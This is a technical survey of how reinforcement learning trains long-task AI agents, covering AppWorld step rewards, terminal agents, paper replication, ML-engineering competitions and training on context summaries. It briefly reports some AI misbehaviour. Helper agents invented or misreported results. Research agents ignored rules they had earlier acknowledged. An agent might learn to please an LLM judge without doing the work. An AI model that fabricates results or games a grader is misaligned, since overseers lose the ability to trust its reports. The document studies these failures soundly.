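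Software faults may matter as much as any of these choices. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before Pu and colleagues made their AppWorld server reliable, and comparable methods reached 73 to 74% afterwards. If the server crashes during a good attempt and the grader records a failure, an outcome reward discourages everything the agent did in that attempt. Differences in scores between papers could therefore partly reflect how reliable their servers were.

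### Paying for progress along the way

Ma and colleagues argue for a denser reward signal. Suppose a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 6:00 and the alarms named Gym and Work turned off. In one attempt, the agent reads the list of alarms and stops. In another, it moves the wake-up alarm and turns off Gym but leaves Work on. Both attempts fail, so an outcome reward gives both zero. If every attempt in the group fails, the model learns nothing from the fact that the second attempt got further than the first.

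The ProCredit method reruns the final tests after every turn of training. If $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of tests that pass after turn $t$, the reward for that turn is

$$r_t=0.5\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

Moving the alarm and turning off Gym each pass one of three tests and earn 0.167. An action that undoes earlier progress loses reward. Finishing the task earns another 1, so a success always scores higher than a failure.

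The method then gives each turn credit for everything that follows it. With $R$ for the final outcome and $T$ for the last turn, the return from turn $t$ onwards is

$$G_t=R+0.5\,(\Phi_T-\Phi_{t-1})$$

The update compares this return with the average over all turns in the group, and combines the result with the usual comparison between whole attempts. Reading the alarm list changes nothing in the apps and earns no progress reward itself, but its return includes the reward for later progress. In the half-finished attempt, reading the list and moving the alarm get the same credit, and declaring the task finished gets the least.

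Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes (4B means 4 billion parameters). The scores for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 19.5 | 37.3 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Best outcome-only method | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Progress added to each attempt's total | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Progress credited turn by turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

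ProCredit beats the best outcome-only method by 4.1 points with the 4B model, but by only about 1 point with the 9B model and almost nothing with the 35B model. Even the 4B lead is uncertain, because the outcome-only method's scores had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across three runs. ProCredit's lead over ordinary GRPO at 4B is more certain. Adding progress only to an attempt's total score didn't help consistently, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which turns made the progress.

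This fits the argument about signal coverage fairly well. Smaller models fail more often, so more of their groups contain only failed attempts. At 4B, 55% of those groups contained differences in progress that the model could learn from. Pu and colleagues could do without this information because they made 259,200 attempts, compared with about 10,000 in each of Ma and colleagues' AppWorld runs. Step rewards may mainly reduce the number of attempts needed, which would matter a great deal when each attempt is a research project that takes hours. But no one has compared step rewards with finished-task rewards using the same model and the same total compute.

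Rewarding progress could also weaken the incentive to stay coherent. The progress measure counts only tests that fail at the start, so it excludes tests for unwanted changes, which pass until the agent makes one. An agent that reminds every friend when only the roommates needed reminding would still earn full credit for progress, and would lose reward only through the final outcome. ProCredit limits this problem by keeping the final outcome as the largest part of the reward.

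Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, for example by 5% for each turn of delay. When Ma and colleagues did this, scores fell by about 3 points for the 4B model, 10 for the 9B and 13 for the 35B. The two smaller models also used fewer turns, and their scores fell most on the medium and hard tasks. An extra turn spent checking an earlier result delays every later reward, so discounting teaches an agent to skip the check unless it clearly improves the outcome.

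### Counting tests in a Linux terminal

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used partial credit at a much larger scale in *T1*. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to do tasks in a Linux terminal, such as finding which of hundreds of versions of a program introduced a fault, then fixing the fault. The agent could take more than 300 turns. At the end, a program ran the task's tests, and the reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20.

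This reward is more fine-grained than pass or fail, but it still comes only once per attempt. A second model, called a critic, learned to predict the final reward from each point in an attempt, and the training update used those predictions to estimate which actions had helped.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, the model rose from 49.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 64.0% after reinforcement learning. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%. That run also used different tasks, started from the model before fine-tuning and had an untrained critic, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The 64.0% is the best score among several checkpoints that the researchers tested on the benchmark itself, so it may slightly overstate the model's performance.

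Some variants failed in experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model. Rewarding the number of passed tests led to longer and longer attempts, which still grew past 50 turns when a length penalty was added. By contrast, the large model's training attempts only doubled in length before levelling off. In other runs with the 27-billion-parameter model, changing the learning rates made the critic's predictions much more accurate, but the agent's reward stayed flat.

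Longer attempts are not necessarily more coherent, because an agent can learn to keep going without learning to recognize when its approach is wrong. In one evaluation, the trained model averaged 94 turns per task, three times as many as before reinforcement learning, yet its success on the hardest tasks rose only from 30% to 33%. On six tasks it failed, it took between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time. GPT-5.6 Sol took between 6 and 40 turns on the same tasks, though it was allowed to read and write more.

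Rewarding the fraction of tests passed also means that failing one test lowers the reward only slightly. Suppose a grader applied twenty tests to the bird project, and one checked that the conclusion was about the rare species. A report on average accuracy that passed the other nineteen would earn 0.95, but an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0. If incoherence usually shows up as one failed test among many, the all-or-nothing reward penalizes it far more, provided that the agent succeeds often enough to learn from that reward.

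### Practising from the middle of a task

All these agents attempted whole tasks, no matter when they were rewarded. Rewarding steps is therefore different from training on subtasks, and ProCredit's results provide little evidence about whether an agent could learn from separate stages.

*PivotRL* (2026) comes closer to subtask training. It takes recorded attempts by an expert, stops at a chosen turn and has the model try that turn several times. It keeps only the turns where some tries succeed and others fail, and rewards any action that a checker finds acceptable at that point. This avoids having to run every task to the end. But the model always continues from the expert's work, like the agent in the bird project that gets a tidy folder, and never from its own earlier mistakes. The reward also doesn't depend on what happens later.

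*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a method with almost the same name, PIVOT-RL, that combines the two kinds of practice. Apodex uses it to train an agent to work with files, search and code. After an attempt, Apodex looks for the point where the agent went wrong, for example by misusing a tool or failing to revise an assumption. It then restores the files and programs to their state at that point, adds a short hint and has the agent continue. Training mixes these continuations with complete tasks without hints.

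For the bird project, such an exercise might start just before the agent writes the analysis script, with a hint that the split was saved earlier. The agent would practise the handover between stages, which an isolated exercise on writing analysis scripts would leave out. Because it starts from its own work, it would also have to deal with any untidy files it had left. This could train coherence efficiently, since the agent wouldn't have to repeat hours of work to reach the difficult moment.

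Apodex reports that scores on search, knowledge and science tasks rose steadily with more reinforcement learning. The training mixed continuations with complete tasks, so these scores can't show how much the continuations contributed or whether the complete tasks were still needed.

### Coherence or familiarity with the apps

A model can improve at AppWorld without becoming better at keeping a task consistent. The apps have 457 functions, and an agent that learns to log in before searching, or to read a function's documentation before using it, will make fewer errors at every step. Chen and colleagues' agent learned such habits, and its code errors per turn fell by almost two thirds.

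CANOPY raised the score on the challenge tasks by 46 points, even though some of their apps were absent from training. The gains therefore go beyond memorising particular apps. But the new apps work in broadly the same way as the old ones, so general habits for using AppWorld would carry over to them.

Evidence from outside AppWorld is less encouraging. Ma and colleagues also tested their agents on function-calling tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, some of which take several turns. GRPO training on AppWorld raised the 4B model's AppWorld score from 17.8% to 66.3%, but its score on the multi-turn function-calling tasks only rose from 52.4% to 53.5%. The 9B model's multi-turn score didn't change. If AppWorld had taught a general skill of keeping long tasks consistent, these multi-turn scores would likely have risen more, unless the function-calling tasks mostly test something else.

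AppWorld would suit the missing comparison. Researchers could split the reminder task into finding the roommates, selecting the old payment requests and sending the reminders, then train one copy of a model on each part separately, with correct inputs. They would train another copy on the whole task, using the same number of training tokens. Both copies would have the same apps and documentation, so both could learn how the apps work.

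The researchers could then put a wrong name on the roommate list halfway through a test task and leave the correct information in the phone's contacts. An agent that only knows the apps well would send the reminder without an error, but one that has learned to keep its work consistent might check the list against the contacts first.

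## Paper replication: training on whole research projects

Research projects are harder to train on than AppWorld tasks because one attempt can take half a day and no short program can check the result. The closest published experiment trained an agent to rebuild the code behind machine learning papers. Imitating a stronger model raised the agent's score by 17.3 points out of 100, and reinforcement learning on whole projects then added 6.7. The researchers didn't train a comparison copy on separate stages, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have worked as well.

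### Rebuilding the code behind a paper

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters for PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 machine learning papers. The agent gets a paper, notes that supply some missing details, and 12 hours. It must identify the main experiments and write code for them. It may browse the web but not look at the original code. A language model then grades the agent's code against a rubric from the paper's authors. The rubric divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements and gives partial credit for each.

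One of the papers is about choosing a small subset of training data that works nearly as well as the full set. Its notes specify that two of the experiments use exactly the same neural network. An agent that writes the second experiment hours after the first has to go back and reuse that network.

The test's twenty papers are too few to train on, and training on them would invalidate its results. Liu and colleagues therefore had one agent collect papers from three leading conferences and another write a rubric for each, based on the paper and its official code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to replicate these papers, and the researchers kept thousands of its better attempts as examples to imitate.

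### Fitting a twelve-hour attempt into training

An attempt can run to hundreds of turns, too many to fit in the model's context window. Liu and colleagues cut each attempt into overlapping pieces and started every piece with the assignment and the part where the agent reads the paper. A piece from the ninth hour therefore contains the paper and some recent work, but not most of what happened in between.

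Pinning the paper in this way protects the goal, so the model never has to recover an assignment it has lost. Decisions from the middle of the project do drop out of view, however. To find out which network it used in the first experiment, the agent has to open its own files. Training on such pieces might teach it to do so. (Other methods have the agent write itself a summary instead.)

Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at every paper, which the researchers considered infeasible when each attempt took 12 hours or more. They set a time limit of two hours, then raised it to four and later to six. When time ran out, the software stopped the agent and a judge model scored whatever code existed. This curriculum keeps the task the same and extends only the time, unlike the curriculum of chained mathematics problems.

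Even the six-hour limit was shorter than the 8.9 hours the model averaged on the test after imitation, so many training attempts probably stopped before the agent had finished. Such a cutoff rewards an agent for writing the most valuable parts first, which is useful but is a different skill from keeping the last part consistent with the first.

The researchers cut these attempts into pieces as well. With $n$ attempts of $K$ pieces each, the advantage of piece $i$ in attempt $j$ is

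$$\hat{A}_{i,j}=Q_{i,j}-\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{j'=1}^{n}\sum_{i'=1}^{K}Q_{i',j'}$$

where $Q_{i,j}$ is the judge's score. The most natural reading is that every piece receives the score of the whole attempt, although the notation would also allow a separate score for each piece. Suppose one attempt scores 60 and another 40, and each has three pieces. The average is 50, so all three pieces of the better attempt get +10 and all three of the worse one get −10.

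Sharing the score across an attempt lets training reward early work for its effect on later stages, even though the model never sees a whole attempt at once. If a well-organised data loader written in the first hour makes a later experiment work, the piece containing the data loader gets credit for it. But, as with any outcome reward, a piece containing a wrong network from the first hour gets the same credit if the rest of the attempt goes well.

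### How much the reward added

The table gives average scores on PaperBench after each step of training.

| Training so far | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 | |
| Imitation of Claude's attempts | 55.92 | +17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 | +1.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 | +1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 | +3.94 |

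Imitation accounts for 72% of the total improvement. The trained model still scored below its teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 69.75 on the same test. Imitation also made the model work much longer on each paper, from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours, so some of the 17 points may come from not stopping early. Because Claude's examples covered complete projects, this gain isn't evidence for training on separate stages either.

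The gain from reinforcement learning is less certain. Between the end of imitation and the end of training, scores rose on 14 papers and fell on six. Scores on individual papers also varied widely from one step to the next. On a paper about pruning networks, the score went from 31 to 61, back to 31, and then to 64. If we treat the 20 papers as a random sample, the 6.7-point gain has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The true gain is probably above zero, but it could be much smaller than 6.7. The gains in the first two steps, 1.4 points each, could easily be due to chance.

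Liu and colleagues conclude that longer time limits improve performance, but the model had also received more training by each later step. Continuing to train a copy of the model with the two-hour limit would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time per attempt.

There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to teach something about coherence that imitation can't. In their survey, Li and colleagues point out that an imitating model always continues from the expert's history during training, which hides how its own errors would build up. During imitation, the model practises writing hour nine of a project on top of Claude's first eight hours, whereas under reinforcement learning it has to work with its own files, including the bad ones. The researchers who trained the model counted neither repairs nor contradictions, so it is unknown whether this taught it to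 catch its earlier mistakes.

### Small gains on other benchmarks

If training on replication taught the model a general ability to stay consistent through long tasks, the model should also improve at other long tasks. Liu and colleagues tested it on three sets of programming tasks before and after reinforcement learning, and it improved on all three.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points | Standard error |
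|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 304 of 500 | 314 of 500 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (terminal tasks) | 7 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| SEC-bench (software security) | 15 of 300 | 23 of 300 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

None of the gains is clearly larger than chance would produce. Together they amount to 19 more solved tasks, with a standard error of about 17. The standard errors treat the two sets of results as independent. Since both versions of the model attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might be more precise, but it can't be made from the published totals.

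The model also entered 22 machine learning competitions from MLE-bench, which uses past contests from the website Kaggle. It made valid submissions in 14 and won two medals, compared with 12 and one for the earlier version. One was a gold for a score of 0.9585, while the earlier version's 0.9561 in the same competition earned no medal, so medals can exaggerate very small differences in score.

All the results point in the same direction, so some transfer is plausible. But they don't show that practice on replicating papers made the model more coherent on other tasks, because a model that had only become slightly better at programming would produce the same pattern.

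### What the judge could see

Liu and colleagues used the Code-Dev version of PaperBench, in which the judge reads the code but doesn't run it, so a program that looks right but crashes immediately could still score well. The judge can detect that two experiments use different networks when the paper requires the same one, but not that a results table was copied from a stale file, because it doesn't grade results. The scores therefore cover the first half of a research project, from the paper to the code. They leave out running the experiments, reporting the results and drawing conclusions, which is where the bird project went wrong.

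The full version of PaperBench also checks whether the code reproduces the paper's results, but it is expensive. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), which describes an attempt to keep projects consistent through the harness instead of training, puts the cost of one evaluation on all 20 papers at about $832, or $42 per paper. At that price, grading 10,000 training attempts, roughly as many as Ma and colleagues used in one AppWorld run, would cost more than $400,000.

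Because the judge is a language model, an agent might also learn to score well with it without replicating the paper. The researchers reduced this risk by training with one judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, and testing with another, OpenAI's o3-mini. They also checked that both judges, each with its own rubrics, ranked three models in the same order. The models scored 13, 30 and 52 with the test judge and 15, 34 and 61 with the training judge.

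Models that far apart are easy to rank. Group-relative training requires the judge to rank several attempts by the same model at the same paper, which is harder. If the judge's scores for those attempts are mostly noise, training reinforces the wrong attempts. The improvement under a different judge suggests that the scores weren't mostly noise, but their accuracy remains unknown.

### Smaller projects with measurable results

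Machine learning competitions avoid some of these problems. The agent gets labelled training data and unlabelled test data, builds a model and submits predictions, and a program compares them with the hidden answers. Grading the bird project this way would remove the reward for reshuffling. An agent that mixed its own training and test photographs would overestimate its accuracy, so it might choose the wrong classifier and do worse on the unlabelled test photographs.

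In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 Kaggle competitions. The model wrote the entire program, from loading the data to saving the predictions, in a single response. After training, its best result from 128 attempts beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, by 22% on average. But the researchers trained a separate copy for each competition and tested it on that same competition. A copy could succeed by learning what works on one dataset, so the result is weak evidence about coherence on a new project.

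The researchers ran into difficulty because programs that run quickly return their rewards sooner, so in a fixed period the model learns from more of them. If the model writes two programs equally often, and one takes a minute to run while the other takes ten, it gets ten times as many updates from the first. In a competition about predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second, although slower methods did better. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each update by the program's running time. The same bias would work against a research agent that reruns an analysis to check it, since the check makes its attempt slower.

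They also gave partial credit for stages. A program that failed completely got −10, and each completed stage, such as loading the data or training the model, added 0.1. A valid submission got its actual score, generally between −1 and 1, so finishing was worth far more than completing stages alone. A separate, untrained copy of the model inserted the statements that reported progress, which kept the agent from claiming stages it hadn't completed. Average scores rose faster with partial credit. Without it, runs more often failed to produce any valid submission. As in the ProCredit experiments on AppWorld, rewards for stages helped the model reach the end.

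An agent that works over many turns runs code repeatedly, which makes training much slower. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that most of the delay comes from the size of the datasets. They had a group of agents create small competitions with only 50 to 200 training examples each. One agent might turn a contest about photographs of animals into one about road damage, with a hidden rule that links the density of edges in an image to how severe the damage is. Another writes the program that generates the images, and a third writes the grader. The average time to run code fell from nearly 200 seconds to under 15.

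The miniature competitions let Zhou and colleagues train three Qwen3 models on complete attempts. The reward rose as the agent's score passed a series of thresholds set by simpler methods. On the easier MLE-bench competitions, the trained models won medals 20% to 67% more often than models trained only by imitation. These gains are relative and the benchmark is small, so an agent that wins medals in five of 22 competitions needs only one more for a 20% gain. The models also improved with harnesses they hadn't trained with, by up to 32% on a second benchmark, so they had learned more than how to use one harness.

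In this comparison, reinforcement learning on whole tasks did better than imitation, whereas in the replication experiment imitation produced most of the improvement. The two results are compatible because both teams measured what reinforcement learning added after imitation and found an improvement. Neither team trained a model on the separate stages of a competition or a replication.

Imitation alone can improve agents somewhat. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 invent 555 small research tasks with real datasets and then attempt each many times. Qwen3 models trained to imitate about 17,000 of the better attempts improved by 6 to 9% on MLGym, a benchmark in which agents try to improve an existing solution. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the gains were about 4%.

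About 35% of GPT-5's attempts were too long for the model's context window. Cai and colleagues found that leaving these out worked better than cutting off their ends, even though it left fewer examples. They think this is because whole attempts keep causes and effects intact. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on unfinished attempts learns not to finish. The pieces in the replication experiment avoid that problem, since the last piece of each attempt still shows how it ends.

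Imitation also changed how the models failed. Before training, they mostly repeated the same ineffective edits until they ran out of turns. Afterwards, they most often submitted results in the wrong format, which is a coherence failure like the broken interfaces in the fruit-fly pipeline. The researchers say the natural next step is reinforcement learning on their tasks.

### Whole research tasks, with credit for each stage

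Another kind of research task is searching the web and writing up the findings. *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early example of training on whole attempts. The agent was rewarded for correct final answers, and its attempts averaged 23 steps. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, a gain Moonshot AI attributes almost entirely to reinforcement learning. The company argues that training all the skills together works better than building them separately, but it did not report results for an agent built the second way. The questions also have short answers, so an agent could drift from its plan and still earn the full reward.

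For longer reports, a single score may give too little information about what went right. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha et al., 2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. In one attempt the agent fails to gather everything it needs for an experiment, and in another it gathers the right things but misreads the result. Both attempts score 0.4, so ordinary group-relative training treats them the same.

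Their method keeps the whole attempt but divides its reward. The model grades its own attempt from 1 to 5 on each of several fixed skills and names the turn that decided each one. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $g_{i,k}$ is its grade on skill $k$, the share for that skill is

$$r_{i,k}=R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}$$

Suppose the first attempt gets a 2 for gathering and a 5 for interpreting, and the second gets the reverse. The first attempt's reward of 0.4 divides into 0.08 for gathering and 0.32 for interpreting, and the second's into 0.32 and 0.08. The average for each skill is 0.20, so the second attempt is 0.12 above average on gathering and 0.12 below on interpreting. The update reinforces its turns around the gathering and discourages those around the interpretation. Since the shares must add up to the original reward, the model can't raise its total by grading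 itself generously.

On ScienceWorld, this method scored 11.5 points higher than ordinary training. That gain includes the effect of letting the model retry failed attempts and imitate its successful retries. On a research task with web searches and a written report, the difference was within the noise. Terzolo and colleagues explain that the research attempts lasted at most ten turns, so the method had little to separate. The replication attempts, with hundreds of turns, would be a better place to try it. To improve coherence, though, the list of skills would have to include handovers between stages, such as using the saved split in the analysis, which a list with only "splits the data" and "analyses the results" would miss.

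*RubricEM* (2026) also assigns credit stage by stage when training an agent to write long research reports. The agent first writes a rubric for the task, then uses it to guide the research, review and writing. The rubric is an artifact that keeps the goal available in later stages. In the bird project, it might require a conclusion about the twenty rarest species, and the agent would reread that requirement when it reviewed its draft.

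Other researchers train only one stage. *PaperGym* (2026) turns each published paper into a planning exercise. The model gets a research question and writes a plan, and a rubric based on the paper's actual method and experiments determines the reward. The model never carries out the plan, so it can't learn from finding the plan impossible to follow or from forgetting half of it later.

Researchers could therefore make the missing comparison without new kinds of training tasks. Using the papers from the replication experiment, they could train one copy of the model on single requirements from each rubric, with correct code for everything else already in place, and another copy on whole papers. Both copies would train on the same number of tokens. The PaperBench instructions already allow for assignments that cover only one part of a paper.

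### Agents on open research questions

Replication gives the agent a finished design to follow. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents without one. It gave each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of one of two unpublished papers, and asked the original authors to review the result as if for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time for experiments.

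The agents reviewed the literature, handled the engineering and produced complete papers. The authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, to conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, and to dense writing. In the study of tabular data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

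Poor choice of data is mainly a failure of judgement and could happen in a single-stage project. Other faults involved a failure to carry plans and rules from one stage to the next. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. Early on, the agents acknowledged rules about exploration, but they later ignored them. The researchers attribute this drift partly to compaction, in which a summary replaces the agent's earlier history.

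The handover from review to revision also failed. AI reviewers read the drafts repeatedly and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. In about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. In the tabular project, the agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and didn't try a fundamentally new one in the remaining 100-plus hours.

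Yet the agents kept good track of their results. One wrote a single script that reproduced every number in its paper. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five, as instructed. When a late experiment seemed to overturn the main finding of the tabular project, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. These agents were much better at keeping their numbers consistent than at following their plans and instructions. Training that only checks whether a paper's table matches its results file would mostly give them practice at what they could already do.

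Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures. However, the first two agents had left more than half of their money unspent, while this one used up its budget in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing or for scaling up its experiments. These results don't test a training method, but they do show what whole-project training would have to improve.

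Such training would need a grader, and the AI reviewers are an obvious candidate. The researchers suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. If a reviewer gives every draft the same low score, group-relative training has nothing to learn from. A group of eight attempts on this study's terms would also take 48 days of agent time and cost up to $24,000 in model use before the first update.

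## Context summaries: training an agent to write notes for its later self

The agents on open research questions lost track of some early rules partly because summaries had replaced their history. Such summaries are useful for studying coherence because each is a short text that holds most of what the agent will remember of its earlier work. Researchers can train one copy of a model to write better summaries, have another write them from a prompt alone, and measure how much the training helps. In the cleanest comparison so far, training on the summaries themselves added 1.5 to 8 points beyond what the rest of the training had achieved.

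### From a full history to a page of notes

CompactionRL, a training method published in July 2026, uses an agent built on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The agent works on a software task until its history fills 80,000 tokens. The harness then prompts it to write a summary. The prompt repeats the original task and lists what to cover, such as the user's intent, the files examined or changed, the errors so far and the work still to do. The harness builds a new context from only the original task, the summary and the last two exchanges with the tools, then prompts the agent to continue. This can happen up to three times in one attempt.

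Compaction leaves the files on disk intact, but the agent may lose track of what they contain or that they exist. In the bird project, a summary might record that the agent has split the photographs but leave out the saved list of test pictures. The agent that writes the analysis script would then have little reason to look for the list, and might reshuffle the photographs. The user's instructions are safer, because the harness puts them back word for word, much as the replication experiment pinned the paper. But a summary can lose anything the agent has decided or found out since receiving those instructions.

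The model writes a summary token by token, just as it writes a command, so reinforcement learning can treat both as actions. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, built a training method called SUPO on this idea. Suppose an attempt contains $I$ summaries, which divide it into $I+1$ segments. Each segment starts from the task $s_1$ and the previous summary $m_{i-1}$ (the first has only the task), and each except the last ends with a new summary $m_i$. If $R$ is the final reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

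$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{i=1}^{I+1}\;\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{segment }i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_1,m_{i-1},\ldots)\Big]$$

where $a$ is anything the model wrote, including the summary, and the dots stand for what happened earlier in the same segment. The formula holds because the probability of a whole attempt is a product with one factor for everything the model wrote, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The training software can process each segment separately, so no segment has to exceed the context window, yet all of them share the final reward. If attempts whose summaries mention the saved list succeed more often, training makes the model more likely to mention it.

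### More room or better notes

Lu and colleagues compared SUPO with ordinary GRPO, in which the agent had to finish each task in one context window. They used function-calling tasks (CodeGym), hard questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after training, and the total number of tokens each agent could use.

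| Benchmark | GRPO | Total tokens | SUPO | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 32.0 → 44.5 | 32,000 | 32.8 → 47.7 | 32,000 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 28.0 → 39.0 | 64,000 | 31.0 → 53.0 | 192,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.6 → 48.0 | 32,000 | 46.8 → 55.0 | 320,000 |

The largest gain came on BrowseComp-Plus, where the SUPO agent had three times as many tokens as the other agent and made nearly three times as many tool calls. An agent that can search for longer should find more answers even if its notes are mediocre. CodeGym is the fairer test because both agents had the same total number of tokens. SUPO led by only 3.2 points there, but its agent worked in a window of 4,000 tokens, an eighth of the other agent's, so its notes must have preserved most of what it needed.

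The trained agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus also rose from 53% to 60% when it was allowed to write more summaries than it ever had in training, so the skill it had learned still worked over a longer series of summaries.

Training on summaries can also go wrong. SUPO excludes from the update any attempt that runs out of steps or summaries before it gives an answer. When Lu and colleagues removed this rule, the model summarised far less, and its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus reached only 44%. This is probably because the attempts with the most summaries often hit these limits, so penalising them teaches the model to avoid summarising.

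### Isolating the summary

CompactionRL goes further and tests a version trained on everything except the summaries. All agents in the table could use compaction during the test, with the same summary prompt. GLM-4.7-Flash is a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified (SWE) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (TB).

| Reinforcement learning | 4.5-Air, SWE | 4.5-Air, TB | 4.7-Flash, SWE | 4.7-Flash, TB |
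|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Within one context window | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| Across compactions, summaries left out of the update | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| Across compactions, summaries included | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

The headline gains from the first row to the last are 6.6 and 4.9 points for GLM-4.5-Air, and 5.5 and 6.7 points for GLM-4.7-Flash. In the first row, the models were prompted to write summaries and had no reinforcement learning of any kind, so the gains also include whatever the models learned about fixing software.

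The last two rows make a better comparison. In both, the model practised continuing from summaries, but in only one did it get credit for writing them. Including the summaries added 1.9 points on the software tasks and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for the larger model, and 1.5 and 7.8 for the smaller. It is encouraging that all four scores rose, but none of the gains is large relative to the uncertainty. The software scores come from 200 tasks, and chance in the choice of tasks gives each score a standard error of over 3 points. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a gain of 7.8 points means seven more tasks solved.

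The second row bears on the wider question about training on parts, because these models practised work that fitted into a single window and never had to continue from their own notes. Without compaction, this training raised GLM-4.7-Flash's software score from 47.3% to 52.5% within one window. Adding compaction lowered the score to 48.2%, so most of the gain was lost when the model had to continue in a new window. GLM-4.5-Air, however, gained from compaction even though it had never trained with it. A larger model may already write good enough notes to benefit.

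An alternative is to give the agent a bigger window instead of notes. GLM-4.5-Air trained with a single window of 160,000 tokens scored 64.0% on software repair and 22.1% on terminal tasks, slightly below CompactionRL on both. But CompactionRL's four windows of 80,000 tokens hold twice as much in total, so the comparison doesn't show that notes are better than a full record.

Other developers have taken up the method. CompactionRL was part of the training of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, and *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes using it in the last stage of training Occamy-1.0, an agent for office work. Occamy's developers train it on summaries that the model wrote itself. When the harness has written or cut the history, the model receives the result as input but isn't trained to produce it, because the model didn't generate that text. Occamy scored 82.2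 on Claw-Eval, a set of office tasks, up from 69.5 for the model it started from. Its training also included imitation, an earlier round of reinforcement learning and a merger of two separately trained models, so the improvement is weak evidence that training on summaries helped.

### What got better in the notes

CompactionRL also used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to grade the summaries from 0 to 5. It compared an agent trained with the full method to one trained with reinforcement learning in a single window, on 79 software tasks where at least one of the two had needed a summary.

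| What the summary should do | Trained in one window | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the task's requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Record the current state of files and tests | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Record failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Give correct next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Help the agent continue without repeating work | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Overall | 3.30 | 3.52 |

This is one of the few direct measurements of coherence in the training experiments, since the first two rows cover whether the goal and the artifacts survive the handover. The overall improvement is modest, and its 95% confidence interval (0.02 to 0.42) only just excludes zero. The share of very low scores (0 to 2) fell from 22.2% to 11.9%. The judge could see how each attempt continued after the summary. It was instructed to use this only when grading usefulness, but seeing an attempt go wrong may still have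 affected its other grades.

One pair of attempts shows the harm a bad summary can do. The agent trained in one window had seen a database test fail and later pass, but in its summary it listed the old failure as current. After compaction, it kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and the attempt failed. The stale results file in the bird project was a similar problem. The CompactionRL agent recorded in its summary which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had damaged the source code, and it used this to repair the file and finish the task.

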